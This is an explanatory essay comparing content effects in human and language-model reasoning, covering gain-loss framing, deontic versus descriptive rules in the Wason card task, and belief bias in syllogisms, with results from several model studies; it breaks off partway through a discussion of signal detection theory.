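# Why language models reason well in one scenario and badly in an equivalent one, and whether debiasing carries over

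## What it means for reasoning to depend on content

A content effect is a difference in answers between two equivalent problems, caused by what the problems are about. Problems are equivalent here if they have the same logical form, or the same payoffs and probabilities, and differ only in the story around them. Psychologists have documented content effects in people since the 1920s, and researchers have since found them in large language models. *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (2026) lists the main studies of both people and models. Because of these effects, how a person or model handles one version of a problem may not show how they will handle another.

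The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published a simple example in 1979. In one problem, a person receives $1,000 and then chooses between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000. In its twin, a person receives $2,000 and then chooses between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000. Most people take the sure $500 when the choice concerns gains, and most people gamble when it concerns losses. Yet the final amounts are identical:

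| Problem | Sure option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Receive $1,000, then gain | $1,000 + $500 = $1,500 | $1,000 or $2,000, with equal chances |
| Receive $2,000, then lose | $2,000 − $500 = $1,500 | $2,000 or $1,000, with equal chances |

Kahneman and Tversky gave the two problems to separate groups, so they did not show that any individual answered inconsistently. But the majorities in the two groups chose opposite options, which means the wording changed many people's choices.

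Language models can show the same reversal. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) gave the pair of problems 100 times each to models released in 2023 and 2024. Both problems were in a single prompt, with an instruction to treat them as separate. In every run, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro took the sure gain but gambled on the loss, reversing themselves within one response, while Llama 3 70B took the sure option for both problems. All four models are far behind the strongest models of late 2026, so the result is weak evidence about how those would choose.

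### Three standards for a right answer

Calling an answer wrong requires a standard, and studies of content effects mostly rely on three.

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are true. "All A are B; all B are C; therefore all A are C" is valid whatever the letters stand for, so a valid argument can have an absurd conclusion. Researchers use this difference between validity and plausibility to study how content affects reasoning. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) explains that the task, a competition on reasoning with syllogisms (short arguments of this kind), sorts its items by both properties. The competition measures the content effect partly by the gap in accuracy between plausible and implausible arguments.

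Expected utility applies to choices under risk. A rational agent gives each possible outcome $x_i$ a utility $u(x_i)$, weights it by its probability $p_i$, and picks the option with the highest total:

$$EU = \sum_i p_i\,u(x_i)$$

For a person who already owns $W$, both of the 1979 problems reduce to comparing $u(W+1500)$ with $\tfrac{1}{2}u(W+1000)+\tfrac{1}{2}u(W+2000)$. A cautious person may prefer the sure amount and a bold one the gamble, but the theory rules out strictly preferring the sure amount in one problem and the gamble in the other. Bini and colleagues counted only the cautious pattern as rational, which is narrower than the theory requires.

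Bayes' rule applies to beliefs. It gives the probability of a hypothesis $H$ after evidence $E$ comes in:

$$P(H\mid E) = \frac{P(E\mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}$$

Suppose 1% of patients have a disease, and a test detects 90% of cases but also flags 10% of healthy people. Among 1,000 patients, 9 of the 10 who are ill test positive, and so do 99 of the 990 who are healthy. A patient with a positive result therefore has a 9 in 108 chance of being ill, about 8%. The answer is still 8% if the story is about faulty machine parts and an unreliable sensor with the same rates.

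### Relevant and irrelevant features

All three standards assume that the answer should not change when only the description does. Tversky and Kahneman, in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, call this invariance: "different representations of the same choice problem should yield the same preference." They rank it as the least controversial of the assumptions behind expected utility, so basic that theorists usually leave it unstated. Prospect theory, their account of how people actually choose, drops this assumption. It holds that people value changes from a reference point rather than final wealth, and that each further dollar gained or lost counts for less than the one before. Gaining $500 is therefore worth more than half as much as gaining $1,000, which favors a sure $500 over an even chance of $1,000. The same pattern favors the gamble when the amounts are losses, because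 losing $500 hurts more than half as much as losing $1,000.

People could avoid the reversal by first converting every problem to one standard form, such as the final amounts in the table above. Tversky and Kahneman point out that vision does something like this automatically, so a white circle still looks round and white from a sharp angle in dim light. People don't automatically do anything similar when they compare options.

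Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, give the invariance requirement a form that suits models. They write a decision problem as $e=(x,z)$. The part $x$ holds every feature that affects the payoffs, and $z$ holds the rest of the presentation. In a loan application, $x$ includes income, credit history and the ratio of debt to income, while $z$ includes biographical detail and the tone of the narrative. In the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can accept or leave both with nothing, $x$ includes the sum and the allowed offers. Whether the proposer goes by "Employee 47" or "Player A" belongs to $z$. If payoffs depend on $x$ alone, and each $x$ has a single best response, then a decision maker who always responds in the best way must satisfy

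$$\pi(x,z) = \pi(x,z') \quad \text{for all } z, z'$$

where $\pi$ is the rule that turns a problem into a choice, or into a set of probabilities over choices. The split extends easily to the other standards. For a syllogism $x$ is the logical form, and for a question about evidence it is the probabilities. A content effect is then a change in the answer when only $z$ has changed.

Two parts of $z$ recur throughout the experiments. The scenario is the people, objects and setting of the story. A frame is a way of describing the options that leaves their outcomes and probabilities unchanged, as "gain" and "loss" do in the 1979 pair. Dong and colleagues use the term portability for the degree to which a model's behavior under one $z$ predicts its behavior under another, and their experiments on seven economic tasks found it lacking in the models they tested. Portability differs from generalization,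 which in machine learning usually means performance on new cases described by the same variables. A statistician building a credit model can leave out the applicant's life story, but someone evaluating a language model cannot remove $z$, because the model receives the whole text and a problem has to be told in some way.

The argument assumes there is a single best response. If two options tie, switching between them leaves a person no worse off. The 1979 pair is close to a tie because the sure amount equals the gamble's expected value, so someone indifferent to risk could choose either option in either problem. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, make this point about gambles with equal expected values in general. Indifference does not explain why the majority moves in a predictable direction, but the near-tie makes the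 pair weaker evidence of irrationality than it first appears.

Deciding what belongs in $x$ can also take judgment. A researcher may treat 600 dollars and 600 lives as the same number in two scenarios, but a sensible person might accept a risk with one and refuse it with the other.

### Error, interpretation or information

When answers differ between two supposedly equivalent problems, a reasoning error is only one possible explanation. Another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems shows a clear error. They asked 150 people to make two choices together, knowing that both would count. Most took a sure gain of $240 over a 25% chance of $1,000, and most took a 75% chance of losing $1,000 over a sure loss of $750. Together, those picks give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The rejected options give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which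 is better in every case, whatever a person's taste for risk. Yet 73% of the respondents chose the worse combination. When Tversky and Kahneman showed people the combined options, everybody chose the better one.

Sometimes, though, people give different answers because they understand the problems differently. In the best-known framing problem, a disease threatens 600 people, and the sure option is described either as saving 200 of them or as letting 400 die. McKenzie and colleagues review the argument that readers take "200 people will be saved" to mean *at least* 200, which makes the sure option better than the experimenter intended. In one experiment they describe, the framing effect disappeared once the description of the sure option included both the 200 saved and the 400 not saved. Fisher, of University College London, makes a related philosophical argument that people who do not recognize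 two descriptions as equivalent may not violate invariance by treating them differently. McKenzie and colleagues doubt that the "at least" reading explains the 1979 pair, and they seem right, because hardly anybody reads a sure $500 in a monetary gamble as "$500 or more".

The wording can also carry information. Speakers tend to say that a glass is half empty when it used to be full, and to quote a treatment's survival rate when they think well of the treatment. A listener who rates "85% survive" above "15% die" may be picking up a reliable hint about the speaker's view. McKenzie and Sher tested this by describing a research team as either excellent or poor and asking people to report its record to a manager. People were more likely to report successes rather than failures when the team was strong. So a manager who gives more money to a team with "30 successes out of 50" than to one with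 "20 failures out of 50" is reasoning well, although the two phrases are logically equivalent. This explanation fits descriptions of a single object better than it fits choices between gambles. In the disease problem, both programs get the same positive or negative wording, and McKenzie and colleagues concede that nobody has shown how that would hint at one program over the other.

They add a further defense, which is that people may have no settled preference. Someone may value a hat at somewhere between $10 and $20 without having an exact price for it. If a person's values don't rank two options, the framing may determine which one they choose without either choice being a mistake. This defense seems consistent to me, but it cannot justify a choice like the worse combination above, where the other option is better in every case.

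The same caution applies to models. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) tested GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3 235B and Llama 4 Maverick in November 2026. All six answered directly, and all were much weaker than the strongest models then available. Every topic appeared in both gain and loss wording. Given only the scenario, the models chose the safe option between 27 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 79 (Llama 4 Maverick) percentage points less often under loss wording. These effects are very large, but the safe option stated only the units saved or only the units lost, so the "at least" reading remains possible. An experimenter can check for it by stating both the units saved and the units lost. Telling the reader that a coin toss decided the wording should weaken any effect that depends on hints from the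 speaker, and making one option plainly worse rules out an unsettled preference as the explanation.

### How developers make a language model

A language model begins as a network that predicts text. In pretraining, developers run it over an enormous body of writing and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it assigns a higher probability to each actual next token (a word or piece of a word). *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the quantity that pretraining maximizes:

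$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $D$ for the collection of texts, $x_t$ for the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ for all the tokens before it. (This $x$ is a piece of text, not the relevant part of a problem.) The formula does not separate the form of an argument from its subject matter, and both help to predict the next token.

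The resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the usual steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good responses to example instructions. In preference tuning, it learns from pairs of answers labeled with the one people preferred. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for its own successful attempts. The reward may come from a second network that predicts human preferences, or from a program that checks whether a mathematical answer is correct or code passes its tests.

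A chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. Users can ask almost any model for one, but developers train reasoning models specifically to reason at length before answering. *SARL* (2026) credits reinforcement learning with most of the gains. That training depends heavily on tasks with checkable answers, which are plentiful in mathematics and programming but scarce in fields like medical ethics.

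Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, published the whole development process for one family of models, including the data. They pretrained a base model on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained it on another 100 billion tokens selected to improve mathematics, code and general knowledge. From this base they developed separate models, including Olmo 3 Think, which writes long reasoning before it answers, and Olmo 3 Instruct, which gives short, direct replies. Both went through fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning alone does not make a reasoning model. Their training examples and goals also differ.

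In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave risky choices to 20 models and found two clusters. Reasoning models, including GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, largely chose the options with the highest expected payoff, and it mattered little whether the problem involved gains or losses. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash responded strongly to that difference, more so than the 360 people in the study. Comparisons of models within open families, including Olmo 3, suggested that training in mathematical reasoning was the main difference between the clusters. However, the study used only three basic pairs of gambles, and its consistency formula suggests that the loss versions reversed the sign of the payoffs. If so, the gain and loss versions had different outcomes, unlike the 1979 problems, which describe the same outcomes in different ways.

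### Debiasing and transfer

Debiasing is any instruction, training or change of format meant to reduce a systematic error of judgment. In a simple example, Bini and colleagues told their models to think as a rational investor who follows expected utility, which made the answers modestly more rational. But a content effect may not be an error if it comes from a different reading of the problem or from real information in the wording. In that case, debiasing that makes the answers match across scenarios could make them worse.

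Transfer is the use of something learned on one kind of problem to solve another kind. It is called near transfer when the two kinds look alike and far transfer when they don't. Suppose a person or a model learns from the 1979 pair to work out final amounts before choosing. Doing the same with a new pair of money gambles would be near transfer. Doing it unprompted with two descriptions of a cancer treatment would be far transfer. The learner would have to notice, without dollar signs as a reminder, that the method applies.

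## Rules about duty and permission compared with arbitrary rules

In 1966 the psychologist Peter Wason devised a puzzle that became a standard way to study how content affects logical reasoning. Four cards each have a number on one side and a letter on the other. The visible sides show 7, 8, D and d. The rule is that if a card has an odd number on one side, it has an uppercase letter on the other. The solver has to say which cards must be turned over to find out whether the rule is true of these four.

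Only an odd number with a lowercase letter breaks the rule, so the cards to turn are those that could have that combination. The 7 might have a lowercase letter on its back, and the d might have an odd number. The 8 can't break the rule because it is even, and the D can't because it is uppercase. The answer is therefore 7 and d. For any rule of the form "if p, then q", the cards to turn are p and not-q.

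Usually fewer than 10% of people answer this correctly, according to *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026). The typical mistake is to choose p and q, here 7 and D. But people do well with some other rules of the same form. In 1982, Richard Griggs and James Cox asked people to imagine themselves as police officers looking for underage drinkers in a bar. The rule was that anyone drinking beer must be over the legal age. According to the magazine Nautilus, 75% correctly chose to check the beer drinker's age and the underage customer's drink.

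Wason's rule is descriptive (a claim about what is the case), whereas the drinking rule is deontic (a requirement about what someone must do). The same two cards matter in both problems, but the task changes along with the story. In Wason's problem the solver checks whether the rule is true, and in the drinking problem, whether anyone is breaking it. A lowercase letter behind the 7 would make Wason's rule false, but a sixteen-year-old with a beer only breaks the drinking law, which stays in force.

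### Why rules about duty might be easier

The simplest explanation is familiarity, but Cosmides (1989) reviewed the evidence in *The logic of social exchange* and found little support for it. Most people have heard of underage drinking, so the offending case may come to mind easily. If that were the reason, familiar rules would be easy whether or not they involved a duty. Cosmides counted 19 experiments with everyday rules that involved no exchange of benefits, such as which transport people take to which city. Three produced a large improvement over abstract rules, two a weak one and 14 none. All 16 experiments with rules that set a requirement for receiving a benefit produced a large improvement. Cosmides sorted the experiments herself and had a rival theory to defend, but the difference is hard to explain by familiarity alone.

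Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak proposed in 1985 that people learn a general "permission schema" from dealing with many regulations. Kroger, Cheng and Holyoak (1993), in *Evoking the Permission Schema*, set it out as four rules, which in plain words are:

1. If you take the action, you must meet the precondition.
2. If you don't take the action, you needn't meet the precondition.
3. If you meet the precondition, you may take the action.
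4. If you don't meet the precondition, you must not take the action.

In the bar scenario, the officer must check the beer drinker under the first rule and the underage customer under the fourth. The other two rules require no checks, so the officer can ignore the cola drinker and the 25-year-old. Cheng and Holyoak (1989) argue that the fourth rule leads people to choose the not-q card, which they usually miss in tasks with arbitrary rules.

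The permission schema is more specific than formal logic but more general than memories of particular situations, such as drinking in bars, so it should help people even when a permission rule has no concrete content. Cheng and Holyoak tested this in 1985 with the rule that to take action A, one must first satisfy precondition P. Cosmides reports that 61% chose correctly, compared with 19% for a rule about letters and numbers. She objected that the comparison was uneven because the permission problem cast the reader as an authority checking regulations and stated the rule twice. Noveck and O'Brien (1996), in *To What Extent Do Pragmatic Reasoning Schemas Affect Performance*, also observed that the permission problem had more extraneous features than the standard one.

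Kroger and colleagues responded to such criticism by giving 235 students more closely matched problems. When the cards stated negatives explicitly ("did not fulfil requirement X") and the instructions asked for violations, 47% solved the permission version and 5% solved the arbitrary one. Success on the permission version fell to 18% when the negative card instead read "fulfilled requirement Y", and to 16% when students had to test a guess about what the regulation was. Neither rate was reliably higher than the rate for the matching arbitrary version. A second experiment made it clearer that Y did not meet the requirement, and students did slightly but reliably better with the permission rule (22%) than with the arbitrary one (6%). Framing a rule as an abstract permission does seem to help, but the benefit depends heavily on the wording and on asking people to look for violations.

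Cosmides proposed, more specifically, that natural selection gave humans a specialized procedure for detecting cheats. She argued that cooperation could not have evolved unless people could spot those who take a benefit without giving what is required in return. To rule out familiarity as the explanation, she invented a culture with the rule that any man who eats cassava root must have a tattoo on his face. In one story cassava was a rationed benefit that men had to earn, while in another the rule merely described which men ate what. Among 24 Harvard students, 75% chose the logically correct cards after the first story, compared with 21% after the second and 46% for a familiar rule about transport.

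She then reversed the rule: if a man has a tattoo, he eats cassava root. The logical answer is now to check the tattooed man and the man who isn't eating cassava. Someone looking for cheats would still check the man eating cassava and the man without a tattoo, which are now the q and not-p cards. In a new group of 24, 67% chose those two cards and one person chose the logical pair. So the story about exchange had made people look for cheats rather than reason more logically, and in the original version looking for cheats happened to give the logical answer.

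This result does less to decide between Cosmides's theory and the schema theory. The reversed rule resembles the third rule of the permission schema, that whoever meets the precondition may take the action. If it brings the whole schema to mind, the first and fourth rules pick out the same two men. Permissions that involve no cheating separate the theories better. Kroger and colleagues cite a finding by Cheng and Holyoak that people did better with an abstract rule about taking a precaution before a hazardous activity than with an arbitrary rule. Skipping a precaution may be reckless, but it doesn't cheat anyone, so that finding favors the broader schema. Cosmides reported that all eight of her critical tests, some of them against the schema theory, favored cheater detection.

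A third theory explains the difference without a reasoning mechanism specific to duties. In *Relevance Theory explains the Selection Task*, Sperber, Cara and Girotto (1995) hold that people draw the consequences of a rule that come to mind most easily, stop once the rule seems relevant enough, and choose the cards that test those consequences. "If odd, then uppercase" readily brings to mind an odd number with an uppercase letter, so people choose the 7 and the D. A rule about duty draws attention to the forbidden case, which is p with not-q. The theory predicts that a descriptive rule also becomes easy to test if its context makes p with not-q easy to think of and worth looking for. In *Inept reasoners or pragmatic virtuosos?*, Girotto, Kemmelmeier and colleagues (2001) had the same people test one rule both descriptively and deontically, and could steer them toward either pair of cards in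 both versions. This counts against any theory that explains the difference by duty alone.

### When the wrong card is informative

Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argued in 1994 that choosing p and q can be sensible. According to their theory, optimal data selection, people treat the cards as a sample from a larger population and pick those that should be most informative about whether the rule holds in that population.

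Here is a simplified version of the calculation. A gardener wonders whether a certain fungus always causes leaf spots. Ten percent of plants have the fungus and 20% have spots. The gardener thinks it equally likely that the fungus always brings spots and that the two are unrelated. Entropy measures this uncertainty in bits:

$$H=-\sum_i P(h_i)\log_2 P(h_i)$$

Here $h_i$ are the competing hypotheses. Two equally likely hypotheses give 1 bit of uncertainty, and certainty gives 0. The expected information gain from examining a plant of type $c$ is the present uncertainty minus the average uncertainty left afterward:

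$$EIG(c)=H_{\text{before}}-\sum_o P(o\mid c)\,H_{\text{after }o}$$

where $o$ runs over what the gardener might find. Take a spotted plant, which corresponds to the q card. If the rule is true, half of the spotted plants have the fungus, and if it is false only a tenth do. The gardener therefore has a 30% chance of finding fungus, which would raise confidence in the rule from 50% to 83%. The other 70% of the time there is no fungus, and confidence falls to 36%. On average 0.85 bits of uncertainty remain, a gain of 0.15.

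Checking a plant without spots, the not-q card, has only a 5% chance of revealing fungus, which would refute the rule. Otherwise, confidence in the rule rises from 50% to 53%. The expected gain is just 0.05 bits, compared with 0.61 for an infected plant and 0.01 for an uninfected one, which puts the cards in the order p, q, not-q, not-p. People's choices can follow the same order. In Kroger and colleagues' arbitrary problem with open negatives, 75% of students turned over p, 60% q, 40% not-q and 30% not-p.

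The order depends on the features being rare. If 80% of plants had spots, a spotted plant would offer about 0.001 bits, while an unspotted one would still offer 0.05. The theory therefore predicts that people will choose the not-q card more often as q becomes more common. For deontic rules, Oaksford and Chater add the value of catching an offender, because an inspector already knows the rule and has nothing to learn about its truth. In *Information gain explains relevance which explains the selection task* (1995), they also answered Sperber and his colleagues by arguing that information gain makes a card relevant.

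The obvious reply is that Wason's question concerns only the four cards. Turning over the D can't reveal a violation, however informative it might be elsewhere. Kroger and colleagues even told their students not to turn over a card unless its other side could show a violation, and 60% of those with the arbitrary problem still chose q. Odd numbers aren't rare either, so the theory has to assume that people bring expectations from everyday life into the puzzle. Those expectations may well explain why people choose q, but the choice is still a mistake when the instructions are so clear.

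A different reading of "if" doesn't seem to explain the errors either. Some people might take the rule to mean that only odd numbers go with uppercase letters. But when Kroger and colleagues explicitly told another 95 students that their rule didn't work both ways, only 5% solved one version of the problem and 14% the other.

### Matching words or seeking confirmation

Wason first attributed the choice of p and q to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for cases that fit a rule. The British psychologist Jonathan Evans proposed matching bias instead: people pick the cards that the rule mentions and overlook any "not". With the original rule, both biases lead to 7 and D. Adding negations separates them:

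| Rule | Correct cards | Confirmation bias | Matching bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| If odd, then uppercase | 7, d | 7, D | 7, D |
| If odd, then not uppercase | 7, D | 7, d | 7, D |
| If not odd, then uppercase | 8, d | 8, D | 7, D |
| If not odd, then not uppercase | 8, D | 8, d | 7, D |

Abe and colleagues recount that, with the second rule, people still tend to choose the 7 and the D. Their answer is now correct, but probably not because they reason better. Another of Evans's experiments, from 1983, suggests the same. He asked people to judge examples against rules such as "if the letter is not K, then the number is 3". When an example had a letter other than K and the number 5, 66% recognized that it contradicted the rule. When the example said "not 3" instead of "5", 83% did. The contradiction was easier to see when the example repeated the number in the rule.

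Optimal data selection can explain some of this without matching. "Not a musical instrument" is true of almost everything, so q is very common in a rule that ends this way. As with the 80% of plants that have spots, the informative card is then the one showing an instrument, which also matches the word in the rule. This explanation works less well for "not uppercase", because lowercase letters are not a much larger category than uppercase ones.

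### The card task with language models

Abe and colleagues published 160 such problems in March 2026, half with deontic rules and half with descriptive ones. They wrote 20 rules of each kind and turned each into four versions by adding negations, as in the table above. They gave the problems to nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, released in late 2024 and 2025. An answer counted as correct only if it named exactly the two right cards. These are the percentages when the prompt contained no worked examples:

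| Model | Deontic rules | Descriptive rules |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (reasoning) | 100 | 70 |
| Qwen3 32B (reasoning) | 98.8 | 60 |
| Qwen3 14B (reasoning) | 97.5 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b (reasoning) | 67.5 | 40 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.5 | 38.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.5 | 52.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 58.8 | 28.7 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 36.2 | 21.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 17.5 | 12.5 |

Abe and colleagues also tried prompts with worked examples and, for the five models without reasoning training, prompts asking for step-by-step reasoning. Under every prompt, every model was more accurate on deontic rules than on descriptive ones, by 5 to 45 percentage points. Reasoning training did not remove the gap. With one example of each kind of rule, Qwen3 32B solved all the deontic problems but only 75% of the descriptive ones. Still, 70% on arbitrary rules is far above the usual human score. All nine models are also well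 behind the strongest models of late 2026, which may no longer have a gap.

The comparison can't show that duty caused the difference. By design, the descriptive rules paired unrelated things, such as multiples of 3 and musical instruments, while many of the deontic rules made ordinary sense, such as the one requiring a nurse to wear gloves if blood is spilled. A model could do better on the deontic rules because they express obligations, or because texts often mention things like blood and gloves together. Some deontic rules were also odd (if the lamp is on, the visitor must enter the room), so not every rule about duty was familiar. But the study had no familiar descriptive rules. Cosmides had included one for this reason, and had also presented the same cassava rule in two ways.

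Some of the descriptive "errors" may also come from the wording. One rule was that if a card does not show a musical note, its opposite side does not contain a word describing a feeling. The correct choices were the cards showing "%" and "Sad", but both gpt-oss models also turned over the card showing "Fast". That is unnecessary if every card has a symbol on one side and a word on the other. However, the sample prompt that Abe and colleagues print does not say so. Read literally, the rule also applies to the "Fast" card, which does not show a musical note, so its back needs to be checked for a feeling word.

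The wider results fit this explanation fairly well. On descriptive problems without worked examples, the four reasoning models chose the card showing a true consequent at most 10% of the time when the first half of the rule was affirmative. They chose it between 10% and 60% of the time when the first half was negated, which is when that card matters under the literal reading. The deontic cards, which described things like the weather and what a guard was doing, left less doubt about what was on the back. Part of gpt-oss-120b's 30-point gap may therefore reflect an incomplete description of the cards.

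The negated rules give clearer evidence about matching bias. On deontic problems with an affirmative first half, gpt-oss-20b chose the correct not-q card 55% of the time when the second half was also affirmative, and 95% of the time when the second half contained a "not", which made the correct card the one the rule mentioned. Confirmation bias would have led the model to keep choosing cards that fit the rule. Llama 3.3 70B similarly preferred cards that matched the words in the rule. However, gpt-oss-120b and the two Qwen models always chose the not-q card in the deontic problems, with or without negation, so not all models show this bias.

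### Earlier models and familiar rules

An earlier study, *Evaluating the Deductive Competence of Large Language Models* (Seals and Shalin, 2024), varied duty and familiarity separately. Seals and Shalin wrote most of its 350 problems and took 25 from work on belief bias by Andrew Lampinen, Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues. The set included 35 problems in each of four groups: familiar social rules, unfamiliar social rules, familiar non-social rules and unfamiliar non-social rules. Needing a license to drive is a familiar social rule, and needing a book bag to drive is an unfamiliar one.

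The models did better on social rules, and familiarity made no measurable difference. This is weak evidence that duty matters apart from familiarity. The main tests used Guanaco, MPT, BLOOM and Falcon, models of about 7 billion parameters from 2022 and 2023. These models solved roughly 30% of the social problems, compared with about 17% for guessing and above 70% for people. With such low scores, a real effect of familiarity could easily have gone unnoticed.

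Seals and Shalin also swapped the two halves of the social rules, much as Cosmides had done, and accuracy fell. This resembles her result, but the drop alone doesn't show that the models were checking for cheaters, because a model that handled the unusual wording poorly would also score lower.

### Permission and obligation without the cards

If duties were easier for models in general, the advantage should appear in other tasks. In *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025) compared statements about what people must or may do with statements about what is certain or possible. The two kinds share much of their logic, since "you must do it" implies "you may do it", just as "it is certain" implies "it is possible". They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Phi-4, all conversational models from 2024.

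All five models were less accurate about duties than about certainty when they drew inferences from a single premise with no worked examples in the prompt. GPT-4o, for example, scored 84% on duties and 94% on certainty. The order reversed for syllogisms, where GPT-4o scored 78% on duties and 63% on certainty. It also reversed for single-premise inferences when the prompt included worked examples, and GPT-4o then scored 97% on duties and 92% on certainty.

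The single-premise comparison was not quite even, because only the duty problems included disputed inferences. One example is the step from a duty to post a letter to a duty to either post it or burn it. This step is valid in standard deontic logic, but Ozeki and colleagues followed ordinary intuition and marked it invalid. The models tended to accept it. GPT-4o also rejected the inference that people "can choose to" look after their health from the premise that they must. The benchmark counted this answer as wrong, but it was reasonable, since "can choose to" suggests that doing so is optional.

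Other features of the content still affected how well the models reasoned about duty. On the single-premise duty problems, GPT-4o scored 94% when the statements agreed with common sense and 72% when they contradicted it, for example by denying that people have to care for their children.

### What the model results mean for the human theories

Seals and Shalin's results weakly suggest that deontic rules are easier for models even when familiarity is held constant. If so, a system can acquire that advantage by learning from text, which fits Cheng and Holyoak's claim that people build schemas from experience. That advantage wouldn't show that the models use their theory's four rules, and Ozeki and colleagues' mixed results make a single all-purpose schema for duties less likely in the models they tested.

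An advantage for deontic rules in models would also show that the effect can arise without an evolved cheater detector. It would not show that humans lack one, because models learn from human-written text, which may reflect whatever mechanisms people have. Many of Abe and colleagues' rules, such as one requiring a guard to unlock a door when it is sunny, involve no exchange that anyone could cheat on. A better test would give a current model Cosmides's reversed cassava rule and record which cards it chose. A model that applied logic would choose the tattooed man and the man not eating cassava, while one that checked for cheats would choose the man eating cassava and the man without a tattoo. Cheater detection and the permission schema both predict the second choice, so the test would not distinguish between them.

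These studies leave relevance theory and optimal data selection largely untested. Testing relevance theory would require keeping a rule fixed while making its violation more or less noticeable. Testing optimal data selection would require varying how common p and q are and telling the model how common they are. The negated rules come closest to this second test, but a preference for the words in a rule could reflect either matching bias or a preference for rare categories.

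## How believable conclusions distort judgments of logic

In the card task, a new story often changed the reader's job as well, from testing a rule to catching whoever broke it. Syllogisms allow a cleaner comparison, because the job is always to decide whether the conclusion follows. Here is one form with three different contents:

| Version | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Believable | No cigarettes are inexpensive. Some addictive things are inexpensive. | Some addictive things are not cigarettes. |
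| Unbelievable | No addictive things are inexpensive. Some cigarettes are inexpensive. | Some cigarettes are not addictive. |
| Nonsense | No blargs are zimons. Some glorps are zimons. | Some glorps are not blargs. |

All three arguments are valid. Some glorps are zimons and no blargs are, so those glorps can't be blargs. The same reasoning works for the cigarettes, but many people hesitate to accept the second version because they know cigarettes are addictive. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument valid because its conclusion is believable, or invalid because it is not.

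The cigarette examples come from *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (Evans, Barston and Pollard, 1983), whose design became standard. Its invalid arguments keep the form of the premises but swap the two terms of the conclusion. "No addictive things are inexpensive; some cigarettes are inexpensive; therefore some addictive things are not cigarettes" ends with a true statement, but the premises don't guarantee it. If every addictive thing were an expensive cigarette, the premises could still be true, but the conclusion would be false.

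Crossing validity with believability gives four kinds of problem. In the first experiment, 24 students at Plymouth Polytechnic in England judged one of each kind, with the premises inside a short passage about something like police dogs or smoking. Two more experiments followed. These are the percentages of arguments that students accepted as valid:

| Experiment | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
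|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (24 students) | 92 | 46 | 92 | 8 |
| 2 (64 students) | 86 | 62 | 66 | 13 |
| 3 (32 students) | 91 | 53 | 67 | 6 |

In the first experiment, students accepted invalid arguments as often as valid ones when the conclusion was believable. They used logic when the conclusion was unbelievable, but still rejected about half of the valid arguments.

The apparent belief bias in earlier studies could have had other causes, such as people taking "all A are B" to mean that all B are A. Evans and colleagues avoided this problem by using only premises with "no" and "some", which mean the same when A and B are swapped. In the second experiment, one group saw the premises without the passage and showed the same bias. In the third, the researchers twice told students to answer yes if, and only if, the conclusion followed logically, but the bias remained.

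Most of the students also explained their answers, either afterward or while thinking aloud. In the second experiment, 24 of the 29 who accepted a valid but unbelievable conclusion mentioned both premises, compared with 1 of the 19 who rejected it. Some of these explanations may be justifications after the fact. The difference doesn't seem to reflect a division between logical and illogical people, because in the third experiment each student got two such problems, and the answer to one hardly predicted the answer to the other.

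### Worse reasoning or a readier yes

Believability affected acceptance of invalid arguments more than acceptance of valid ones. In the first experiment, students accepted valid arguments 38 percentage points more often than invalid ones when the conclusions were unbelievable, and no more often when they were believable. The pattern was weaker in the later experiments, with differences of 49 points for unbelievable conclusions and 20 for believable ones in the second, and 47 and 24 in the third.

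Evans and colleagues suggested that people may accept a conclusion they agree with and check the logic only when they disagree, in which case belief changes how well they reason. They also considered that people might check every argument without fully understanding that a conclusion has to follow *necessarily*, and so accept a believable one that the premises allow but don't prove. The materials could have contributed too. Raters found the true conclusions very believable, but on average they rated the false ones only about a point below the middle of a seven-point scale.

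In 2010 Chad Dubé, Caren Rotello and Evan Heit challenged the starting point of this discussion. They argued that belief doesn't affect how well people tell valid arguments from invalid ones, only how ready they are to say "valid". Their argument relies on signal detection theory, which researchers also use to study memory and perception. According to the theory, each argument gives the reader some feeling of strength. Valid arguments feel stronger on average, but the two kinds overlap, and the reader says "valid" whenever the feeling exceeds some threshold. If $H$ is the share of valid arguments that a person accepts and $F$ the share of invalid ones, the simplest measure of how well they tell the two apart is

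$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on a bell curve (50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1).

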